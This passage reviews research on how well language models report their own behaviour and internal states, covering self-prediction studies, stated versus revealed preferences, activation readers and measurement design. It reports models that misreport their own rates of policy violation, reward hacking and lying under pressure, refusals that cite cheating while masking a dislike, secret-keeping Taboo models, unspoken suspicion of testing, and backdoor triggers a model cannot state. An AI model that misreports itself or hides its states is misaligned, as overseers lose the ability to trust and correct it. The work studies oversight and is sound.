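Seeing the exact questions helped a great deal, but asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general had no detectable benefit. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. The 0.35 figure comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some noise, so part of that lead may not reflect what the other models knew. A separate comparison avoids this problem by scoring each model's predictions against every model's behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's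 own behaviour and 0.25 with that of others. If the models knew much about themselves, the gap should have been larger.

Models didn't make better use of their own records than of other models' records either. In one test, six models each read some of the measured rates for all six and predicted the remaining ones. The correlation averaged 0.24 when models used their own records and 0.25 when they used those of others.

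### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated what share of each model's measurable behaviour the other models' behaviour couldn't predict:

share = 1 − (r_others / c)²

Here r_others is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation a predictor could reach given the errors in the measured rates. If r_others is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is about 0.44.

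This share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on MMLU, where the models mostly found the same subjects difficult. It was about 0.97 for an airline agent's violations of company policy, on which the models differed widely. The lack of self-knowledge is therefore much more informative in the airline test, though that test had only seven conditions and showed the model only how each conversation began. The share is also an upper limit, since a model may be unable to report some of what is particular to it.

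The best evidence for some self-knowledge comes from testing whether a model can predict the part of its behaviour that the other models' average doesn't. Direct self-reports showed no detectable ability to do this. Predictions made with the exact questions had a correlation of 0.12 with that remaining behaviour, mostly from the evaluations of bias and sycophancy. But a model could also achieve this by picking up details in the questions that the average misses, so it isn't proof of self-knowledge.

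The frontier models' direct self-reports were no better than the smaller models' (a difference of 0.02), although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement. Where frontier models were better at predicting their own behaviour, they were also better at predicting other models' behaviour.

### Why a paired comparison does better

Models predicted their own behaviour better when asked in which of two situations they were more likely to act a certain way than when asked for a rate. Their answers correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.22 and 0.04 respectively. The difference is clearest on PropensityBench, an evaluation in which an agent under pressure can use a forbidden tool. When asked for a rate, every model said it would never use the tool, in any condition. A model can't give that answer when it has to choose the likelier of two situations, and these choices correlated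 with behaviour at 0.21. Comparing two situations may also be easier than estimating a rate for one.

Blandfort and Pawar argue that the gain still isn't self-knowledge. Asking about AI agents in general also doesn't require a model to admit anything, and it recovered a similar amount of information on PropensityBench (0.26). A model that knows which situations tempt AI assistants could choose correctly between two of them without knowing anything about itself. They report no paired comparison about AI agents in general, which would be the most direct test. When the models were given the exact questions, paired comparison lost its advantage and again scored 0.22, against 0.24 for asking for a rate.

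Making answers less embarrassing did not by itself make self-predictions more accurate. In a list experiment, a technique from survey research, the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would show, so it never has to admit to a specific one. Researchers ask with and without the sensitive behaviour on the list, and the difference between the average counts is the estimated rate of that behaviour. These estimates had zero correlation with what the models did.

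### The flattering shift

Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general did change how high a rate they predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they could see the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On MMLU, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so its findings are less certain than the claims they had fixed in advance.

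A generic question is not always more accurate. These are the average errors when models had only a description of the situation, in percentage points above or below the measured rate:

| Evaluation | Question about "you" | Question about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Forbidden tools under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
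| Accuracy on MMLU | −8 | −15 |

On reward hacking, the flattering answers about "you" were nearly right on average, while the generic answers were far too high. Anyone who needs an absolute rate should therefore test both versions against measured behaviour before choosing one.

The researchers also checked whether the generic question did better only because its wording differed in other ways. In the data they used to develop the methods, changing only the subject of the final question from "you" to AI assistants raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.19. Models asked about "you" often seemed to state a policy ("I would not") and answered exactly zero, whereas they more often estimated a frequency when asked about AI assistants. But when the whole description was in the third person, the correlations for the two versions were 0.07 and 0.06, so the generic question's advantage depends on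 how the researcher describes the situation. Asking about the model itself produced no advantage in any of these versions.

### Training a model on its own record

A company could try to fix the problem by training a model on measurements of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, and all four learned to predict the behaviour they were trained on. But the training also changed that behaviour. A measure of how readily a model says "yes" about itself, which was used in the training, moved by 0.27 in Llama but only 0.05 in Gemma. After a large change, a model may describe its old behaviour accurately but its current behaviour badly. Researchers therefore need to measure the behaviour again after training and compare the predictions with the new results.

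Researchers also need to check whether this training has just made the model easier to predict. On the bias evaluation, the training raised the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour by 0.22. But the correlation between Llama's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models also rose, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical. That second increase involves no self-report, so only the remaining 0.09 could count as a gain in self-knowledge. For Gemma, 0.29 of the 0.41 gain remained after the same subtraction, but neither model improved consistently on the other evaluations.

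### Limits of the study

Blandfort and Pawar asked models for single numbers and choices, which can lose conditional detail. For example, a model may give in when the user cites a textbook but not when the user merely insists. It could explain this in a sentence, but not in an answer of "20%". The study therefore doesn't show that free-form self-reports are equally generic. Testing that would require coders to turn each description into predictions for particular situations, then compare them with predictions from another model's description.

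The study also cannot fully determine whether a model that mispredicts its behaviour is ignorant of it or misreporting it. Models might behave differently because they recognise a test, and on some evaluations the safest frontier models misbehaved so rarely that there was no variation to predict. Three of the claims the researchers had fixed in advance failed on the final data, including the claim that the models' small advantage in predicting themselves would be concentrated in PropensityBench and MMLU.

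### Which models are more cautious than others?

Comparing models with one another removes the help that general knowledge of AI assistants can give, because knowing how a typical assistant behaves doesn't reveal which of 25 assistants is the most cautious. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model a 300-item questionnaire about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and had it answer every item 30 times. He then collected 2,500 open-ended replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

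The models' self-reports on the questionnaire were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, but they barely matched human ratings. Across the five traits that emerged from the answers, the correlation between the two averaged 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. The ratings weren't perfectly reliable, but they were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55.

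Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40, although with 25 models even that could be chance. The models' rankings on questions that asked directly about a tendency were unrelated to their rankings on questions that presented a scenario. Contreras also found that self-reports of responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who used only model judges could have concluded that these self-reports were fairly accurate.

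### Stated and revealed preferences

Some studies ask models what they value instead of what they would do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to abstract questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in concrete situations.

Answers can be consistent with one another and still fail to predict decisions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) inferred seven models' preferences from their choices between outcomes and used these to predict further choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy. As the title indicates, however, the preferences did not become incentives for action. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models showed less concern for others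 and the environment in games than in their elicited preferences, and favoured their own payoff more than those preferences predicted.

The size of the gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends partly on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked 16 values from the answers. They made a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They compared the two rankings when the model had to choose a side and when it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", answers they left out of the ranking.

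When the models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the agreement between the two varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. Allowing neutral answers only to the abstract questions raised it to about 0.7, and most other models improved too. Also allowing neutral answers to the dilemmas lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

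The same model can therefore appear to follow its stated values fairly well or not at all. Mahajan and colleagues think the neutral options improved the stated ranking by removing weak preferences that a forced choice would have counted as strong. In the dilemmas, many models chose the neutral options so often that too few decisions remained for a reliable ranking. In that case, a correlation near zero doesn't mean a model acts against its values. "Depends" may also be the most accurate answer to an abstract question about truthfulness and privacy, so a study should report how often models gave that answer instead of only excluding it.

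These neutral options are still constrained answers. For free text, Mahajan and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found that models shifted from "protective" towards "personal" values when they no longer had to choose between two options. A less constrained format can therefore change which preferences appear as well as how strong they seem.

### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

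In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that models' stated preferences closely matched one kind of behaviour, their advice about donations. The researchers asked five frontier models which recipient they preferred in every pair drawn from 72 potential recipients of donations. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to support. The correlations between the preference and advice rankings ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. When the user instead had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.91.

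The pairwise advice question closely resembles the preference question, and its prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have invited the models to use their own preferences. Refusals are less obviously a restatement of the models' answers to the preference question. The researchers measured refusals by repeating each request until the model gave usable advice and counting the attempts. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they preferred less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

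Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. The researchers asked them yes/no questions about short passages and said that correct answers would earn money for a recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did worse, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh the models' preferences when a user needs a task done.

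Some models said they refused because answering would be cheating, although the pattern of their refusals suggested that they disliked the recipient. A developer could have found this preference by asking for paired choices and counting refusals, but would have missed it by reading only the models' explanations.

Slama and colleagues measured preferences only through constrained prompts and warn that the results may not apply to open conversation. Blandfort and Pawar point out that such studies also lack a baseline that predicts behaviour without using the model's own answers. If most models favour the same recipients, another model's stated preferences might have predicted the donation advice just as well.

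## Putting questions to the activations themselves

A model's activations may contain information that the model can't or won't report. Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to play a version of the game Taboo. Each copy has a secret word, such as "moon", and gives hints about it without saying it. Instead of asking a copy for its word, researchers can record its activations and pass them to an activation reader, a second model that takes activations as part of its input and answers in text.

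Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested a reader on these models. It works like this:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer, for one token or several.
2. Write a prompt for the reader that contains a question and one placeholder token for each recorded activation.
3. While the reader processes the placeholders, add the recorded activations to its own.
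4. Let the reader write an answer.

The third step resembles concept injection, with a recorded activation in place of a concept vector:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the reader's activation at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and ‖ ‖ means length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. The same reader can then handle activations from different layers, which often differ in length.

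The reader is usually a copy of the target, since a copy already represents concepts in much the same way. But it doesn't see the target's text, and in the Taboo test it hadn't learned to keep the secret. It can also read activations from a middle layer, before the final layers can suppress a report, as they seemed to in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment. However, the reader is still a language model writing plausible text, so it can confabulate about the target just as the target can about itself.

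### Readers that answer questions

The first reader models had no special training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert the activation of a single token into a prompt chosen by the researcher. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) warn that the choice of prompt, such as a question ("What is the name of the city?") or a sentence to complete ("The name of the city is"), can heavily influence the output. The usual scoring for Patchscopes is also generous. Researchers insert the activation at each of the reader model's layers in turn and count a success if any answer is right, so a model with 32 layers gets 32 chances.

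LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the reader to answer questions. The target receives an instruction, for instance to talk like a pirate, and then has a conversation. The reader gets activations from that conversation, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Training rewards the answer that fits the instruction. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspect that the activations often don't contain the answer, in which case the training rewards guessing.

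Karvonen and colleagues trained readers, which they called Activation Oracles, on the LatentQA questions and two more tasks. In one, the reader answers yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. The second task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples, but it mainly trains the reader to infer the surrounding text.

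On the Taboo models, the reader named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The prompts never mentioned the word, so this is good evidence that the reader extracted information from the activations. Well-chosen prompts to the target model can also reveal the secret. Cywiński and colleagues had the models complete a message that began "The secret is". The reader matched or beat methods like this on only two of three secret-keeping tasks.

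These readers often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. Bauer and colleagues found that repeated sampling helps. On the Taboo task, a reader given one token's activation was right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten samples and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of those answers were right, but this discarded about four-fifths of the cases. Checking for agreement also can't catch a reader that always makes the same mistake, like the models that kept guessing "apple".

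The bias in yes/no answers also appears here. Readers based on Qwen often answer "No" regardless of the question. In a test of whether the target was being sycophantic, one reader's answers were right only 50% of the time. The difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the logits carried information that scoring only the answers would have missed.

Better training questions reduced some of these faults. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be one that the text of the first part didn't answer but its activations might. These questions, along with changes to which activations were used and how strongly they were inserted, raised the reader's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. Its score for avoiding invented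 details rose to about 85%, though they say it still hallucinates frequently.

### Readers that write an open description

A reader that answers questions is only useful if the researcher knows what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader developed at Anthropic that needs no question. Its two modules are both made from the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Anthropic explains that nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, so the company checks whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.

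The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Both modules first learn from summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that reduce the error, while the reconstructor learns to use them. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

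This objective rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The two modules could even develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. A private code is therefore unlikely, but the descriptions could still be false. For example, if the verbalizer always mentions a certain king when the text is about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn that this king means "Korean history", even if the text never mentions him.

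The descriptions do contain this kind of error. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. All these checks concern claims about the text, and a claim about the model itself, such as "the model suspects a trick", can't be checked by reading the text.

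Even so, an open description can suggest something that nobody would have thought to ask. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model began writing in it, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. If they had asked a reader whether the model thought the user was Russian, the question would have suggested the answer.

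The researchers could compare the two formats more directly after fine-tuning the verbalizer to answer questions. Rewording a question, for example from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", then raised or lowered scores by about 10%. The verbalizer also invented explanations. For a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it generated the explanation that users choose the code "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than those in open descriptions, because the verbalizer can build a story around the question.

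One experiment tested whether the model was using the information mentioned in descriptions of its activations. Opus 4.6 had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked it for an odd one. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had less effect. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the answer, although the behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

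### Does the reader tell us more than the text?

A reader can answer correctly by text inversion, reconstructing the target's input from the activations and answering from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested how much of readers' accuracy this could explain, using questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama 3.1 8B reader trained on LatentQA averaged 64% across six kinds of question. The ordinary model, given the text instead of the activations, also averaged 64%. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most of the six kinds of question, answering from these reconstructions worked about as well as using the reader.

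These questions were a poor test because both models already knew the answers. The researchers therefore made up people and taught the target facts about them. They gave the target a person's name and asked the reader about that person:

| What the target had learned | Right country from the text alone | Right country from the trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 36% | 72% |
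| The same countries, shuffled among the names | 2% | 3% |
| Invented names and countries | 0% | 0% |

The reader's apparent success in the first row may have other explanations, since someone can often guess a country from a name and the scoring penalised the ordinary model for its longer answers. Once names were no longer a clue, the reader was almost always wrong. Its answers about the shuffled people matched the original facts better than the facts the target had learned. In a final test, the researchers taught invented facts to the reader but not the target. The reader gave between 12% and 45% of those facts correctly, depending on the topic, although the target's activations couldn't have contained them.

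These results show that a reader's answer may come from its own knowledge, but not that every reader fails in this way. Karvonen and colleagues built a similar set of shuffled facts about people, which their readers had never learned. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for untrained readers to 14% for fully trained ones, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Some of the difficulty lay with the target models, which answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly but were close to chance when the same questions called for "yes" or "no". The facts may therefore not have been stored in a form that was easy to read.

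Readers may be more useful for questions about reasoning than for questions about facts. Bauer and colleagues asked a reader why Qwen3 8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens, the reader averaged 2.10 out of 5 for correctness, better than Qwen did with the full text. With activations from only the last token, it averaged 1.26. Neither score is high, but the first suggests that the activations contained something Qwen couldn't easily infer from the text.

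### Training a model to explain its own computations

Researchers can also train readers on the results of experiments on the target model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains models on three tasks whose answers come from other methods: describing what kind of text activates a feature, predicting how the output changes when researchers replace an activation, and predicting how it changes when they remove part of the input. Training rewards the model for matching the experimental results, which are much closer to the computation than a summary of the text is.

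They compared a copy of the target with a different model that had the same training. For the two prediction tasks, the target was Qwen3 8B, and a prediction had to say correctly both whether the output changed and what it became:

| Change to Qwen3 8B | Trained Qwen3 8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An activation replaced | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| A hint removed from a question | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

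The copy of Qwen clearly did better, which Li, Guo and colleagues count as privileged access. But on the hint task, it could have done so without observing anything, by answering the question without the hint and predicting that the target would do the same. Like the model in *Looking Inward* that predicted its own answers, it has an advantage because it tends to give the same answers as the target. The researchers also point out that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because they trained the explainer but not the target.

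The results for describing features support this more modest reading. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of it scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but reached 74.1 after the researchers trained a mapping from the target's activations to its own. The older Llama 3 8B, a separate model, scored 77.0, about the same as the copy. A reader's success seems to depend on how closely its activations resemble the target's, and using the same model is just the easiest way to ensure that they do.

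This is still a practical advantage for anyone building a reader, because the copy reached 71% of its final score on that measure with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35%. The untrained results are also a reason to be cautious about ordinary self-report. When asked whether removing a hint would change its answer, untrained Qwen answered yes only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions where the answer did change in about half of cases.

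### Which representations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which of a model's internal representations are available for it to report, the set known as the J-space. To find it, the researchers calculated how a small change in an activation at one layer would affect the model's later output:

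J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The fraction describes how the final-layer activation at token t′ responds to a small change at layer ℓ and token t. The average covers the current and all later tokens in 1,000 prompts. The method, called the Jacobian lens, multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and converts the result into word probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens converts the activation directly, without correcting for differences between layers. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, not just those that led to a word in one context.

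In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". It wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. Most of its representations lay outside this space, so a model that fails to report something may be unable to put it into words rather than hiding it.

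The Jacobian lens outputs a list of words, so unlike a trained reader, it can't produce a made-up story. But a list is harder to interpret than a sentence. If "reward" appears near the top, the model could want a reward, expect one or have just read about one. The lens also only finds concepts that fit in a single token. Its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers and shows little but the upcoming word in the last few.

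A reader made from a copy of the target may share the target's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors whose triggers a model can't state but other methods can detect. They are unsure whether their descriptions would reveal such information. So if neither the model nor its reader mentions a trigger, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Using a reader to check a self-report

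Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their reader to look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to being tested. As a control, they did the same with 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work and flagged 4% of them. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned a test.

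Since nobody can observe the suspicion directly, the researchers checked whether the rate changed when it should. Rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic lowered it or left it the same, but a reader that only picked up the style of the text would do that too. Steering is a better test because it changes the activations directly. Adding a vector for being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered it. This supports using the reader to compare conditions, but the researchers warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The reader can also miss suspicion. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the reader flagged suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model voiced it in, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

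Agreement between a model's self-report and a reader is not evidence about the model's state if both go only by the wording of the conversation. Suppose each describes the model as "tense" in 90% of hostile conversations and 10% of friendly ones. If their exceptions are independent, they will agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of conversations. With equal numbers of hostile and friendly conversations, Cohen's κ is 0.64, which looks respectable, but κ is zero when calculated separately for each type of conversation.

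The text of a conversation can make the reader's answer agree with the target's self-report even if the reader never sees the conversation, because the reader can recover much of the text from the activations. The reader may also share the target's learned ideas about how an AI in a hostile conversation ought to feel. The researcher should therefore give the transcript to another copy of the model as an input-only baseline, and check whether the self-report and the reader's answer still agree across conversations that this copy can't tell apart. A better check is to keep the text fixed and change the activations. If the self-report and the reader's answer both change accordingly, the text can't be the reason they agree.

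A reader is most useful as a check when the text doesn't reveal the state, the target has been trained not to mention it, and the reader has already identified similar states that the researchers induced. The Taboo models come close to meeting all three conditions, but most of the reader's answers about them were still wrong. When a reader's answer contradicts a model's denial, the researcher has good reason to run a steering experiment or train a probe, but shouldn't yet conclude that the model is lying.

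## Comparing the two formats on the same trials

Few researchers have collected a constrained answer and a free-form report about the same state at the same moment. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, did this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. With each tool call, a model also had to label its current state in free text, such as "frustrated", and rate how aversive the state was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

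One of the tools was presented as a form of relief that cleared internal caches and returned the system to a neutral state, but it only returned a message to that effect. After using it, the models rated their state 1.17 points lower on average, although the task was still impossible. Szeider calls this a test of semantic invariance, meaning that a report should stay the same when only the wording around the model changes, and all four models failed it.

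The models chose when to use the tool, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. But a neutral tool that reported the system's status lowered ratings by only 0 to 0.57 points, less than the original tool did in every model. In Gemini and Grok, the drop persisted even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore such language. Opus stopped using the tool under that instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to tell whether the drop persisted.

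Szeider also sorted the free-text labels into positive, negative and neutral. After the relief tool, positive labels rose from 34.5% to 39.4% and negative labels fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, but this shift was not significant (p = 0.46). Szeider doesn't claim that the free text was unaffected by the suggestion and is therefore more faithful, and the data don't support that conclusion.

Sorting words into three categories can miss changes that show up on a seven-point scale. A model that went from "exhausted" to "frustrated" might lower its rating from 6 to 5, but both labels count as negative. More than half of the labels were neutral, a category that included every word that wasn't clearly positive or negative. If we treat the 283 uses of the tool as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 13 in the share of positive labels. To show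 that the labels moved less than the ratings, a researcher would have to test that difference directly, not just find that one change was significant and the other wasn't.

The ratings may have been unfaithful, or they may have accurately reported a change that the tool's description caused inside the models, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. Szeider's data can't distinguish these explanations, though reading a probe before and after the tool call might. In both cases, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

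### A design that changes only the format

Szeider's models gave both reports in the same tool call, so they could have chosen a rating to fit the label, or the reverse. A cleaner comparison would go like this:

1. Manipulate one state. For example, inject a concept on half the trials and nothing on the other half.
2. Copy the conversation just before the question. Ask the closed question in one copy and the open question in the other.
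3. Give both questions the same background, such as an explanation that a researcher may have injected a thought.
4. Code the free text for the proposition in the closed question. If that question is whether the model detects an injected thought, a reply that only mentions bread doesn't count as "yes".
5. Sample both answers at the same temperature. Report any results from logits separately, because free text has no equivalent.

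Separate copies matter because even an innocuous question can change what the researcher wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, asking a model to rate its state moved the probe score for that state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without the question. A question about the length of the model's last reply moved the score just as far. Some of this shift may come from the model preparing to write a digit, since the researchers read the probe at the start of the answer. Even so, a second question in the same conversation would start from different activations than the first.

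If the conversations can't be copied, half should begin with the open question and half with the closed one. The researcher can then compare the formats using only the first answer from each conversation, and use the second answers to estimate how much the first report influences the second.

The way free-text answers are coded can by itself create a difference between the formats. In the gender-bias study by Merzlyakova and colleagues, a model coded these answers, using an "unknown" category that combined refusals, evasions and answers that recognised a real ambiguity. The tested models may therefore have looked less biased in free text without being so.

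The right controls depend on the claim, and each format needs its own version:

| Claim | Control for the closed question | Control for the free text |
|---|---|---|
| The model noticed an injected thought | An unrelated question whose answer is "no", under the same injection | An unrelated request under the same injection, to see how often the concept appears anyway |
| The report follows the state, not the wording | A version in which "no" reports the state | A prompt that suggests the state on trials without it |
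| The model has privileged access | Another model answers from the transcript | Another model writes a report from the transcript, and the same coders judge it |
| The report predicts behaviour | Another model predicts the behaviour | Coders turn another model's description into predictions |

### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher runs this design with 100 injected trials and 100 controls. The model answers "yes" to the closed question on 60 injected trials and 20 controls. In free text, it mentions an injected thought on 25 injected trials and 1 control.

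| Measure | Closed question | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| False positives | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Chance that a positive report is right, if 5% of cases have the state | 14% | 57% |

On d′, which discounts a general lean towards "yes", free text does better:

closed: z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.253 + 0.842 ≈ 1.10

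free text: z(0.25) − z(0.01) = −0.674 + 2.326 ≈ 1.65

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of injected trials the model reports and the share of controls it leaves unreported. That gives (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70 for the closed question and (0.25 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.62 for free text, which reverses the ranking.

The reversal happens because the model has a much stricter threshold for mentioning the state in free text than for answering "yes". d′ is meant to remove the effect of that difference, while balanced accuracy is calculated from the answers as given. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, free text could reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.80 with a lower threshold, whereas the closed question could reach only 0.71. But there may be no way to lower the threshold without changing the question. For someone who must use the reports as given, 0.62 is the more relevant figure.

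Neither score reflects how common the state is. If 500 of 10,000 conversations contain it, the closed question flags 300 of those and 1,900 of the others, so only 14% of its 2,200 flags are right. Free text flags 125 conversations that contain the state and 95 that don't, so 57% of its flags are right. The closed question is better for a first screening if someone can check all 2,200 flagged conversations. If each flag interrupts a customer's work, free text may be better, although it misses 375 of the 500 cases. The absence of a free-text flag is weak evidence that the state is absent, since 3.8% of the unflagged conversations contain it, compared with 5% overall.

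The free-text results depend heavily on a single false positive in 100 trials. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Across that range, d′ for free text would fall from about 2.8 to 0.93, which is lower than for the closed question. It is therefore unclear from these trials which format has the higher d′. The 57% is just as uncertain, and would fall to about 20% if the false-positive rate were 5.4%.

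Running more controls would help most. With 10 false positives in 1,000 controls, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 1.8%, and d′ at that limit would still be about 1.4. Most of the remaining uncertainty would then come from the other rates.

### Why two reports can share an error

When the two formats agree, it is tempting to treat one as confirmation of the other. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explained why agreement alone is not enough. Every score reflects both the trait the researcher wants to measure and the method of measuring it. To separate the two, researchers need to measure several traits, each by several methods, and calculate the correlations between all the measures. The resulting table is a multitrait-multimethod matrix, and Campbell and Fiske look for four things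 in it:

1. Different methods agree about the same trait.
2. This agreement is higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It is also higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits are related to one another in a similar way whatever the method.

Measures often fail these tests. In one example from 1934, schoolchildren rated their peers' courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Perhaps the children gave classmates they liked high ratings on everything.

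For a language model, the traits might be calm and focus, and the methods a rating, coded free text and a probe. Here are some invented results from such a matrix:

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Calm in the rating and calm in free text | 0.60 |
| Calm in the rating and focus in free text | 0.55 |
| Calm in the rating and focus in the rating | 0.65 |
| Calm in the rating and calm in the probe | 0.15 |

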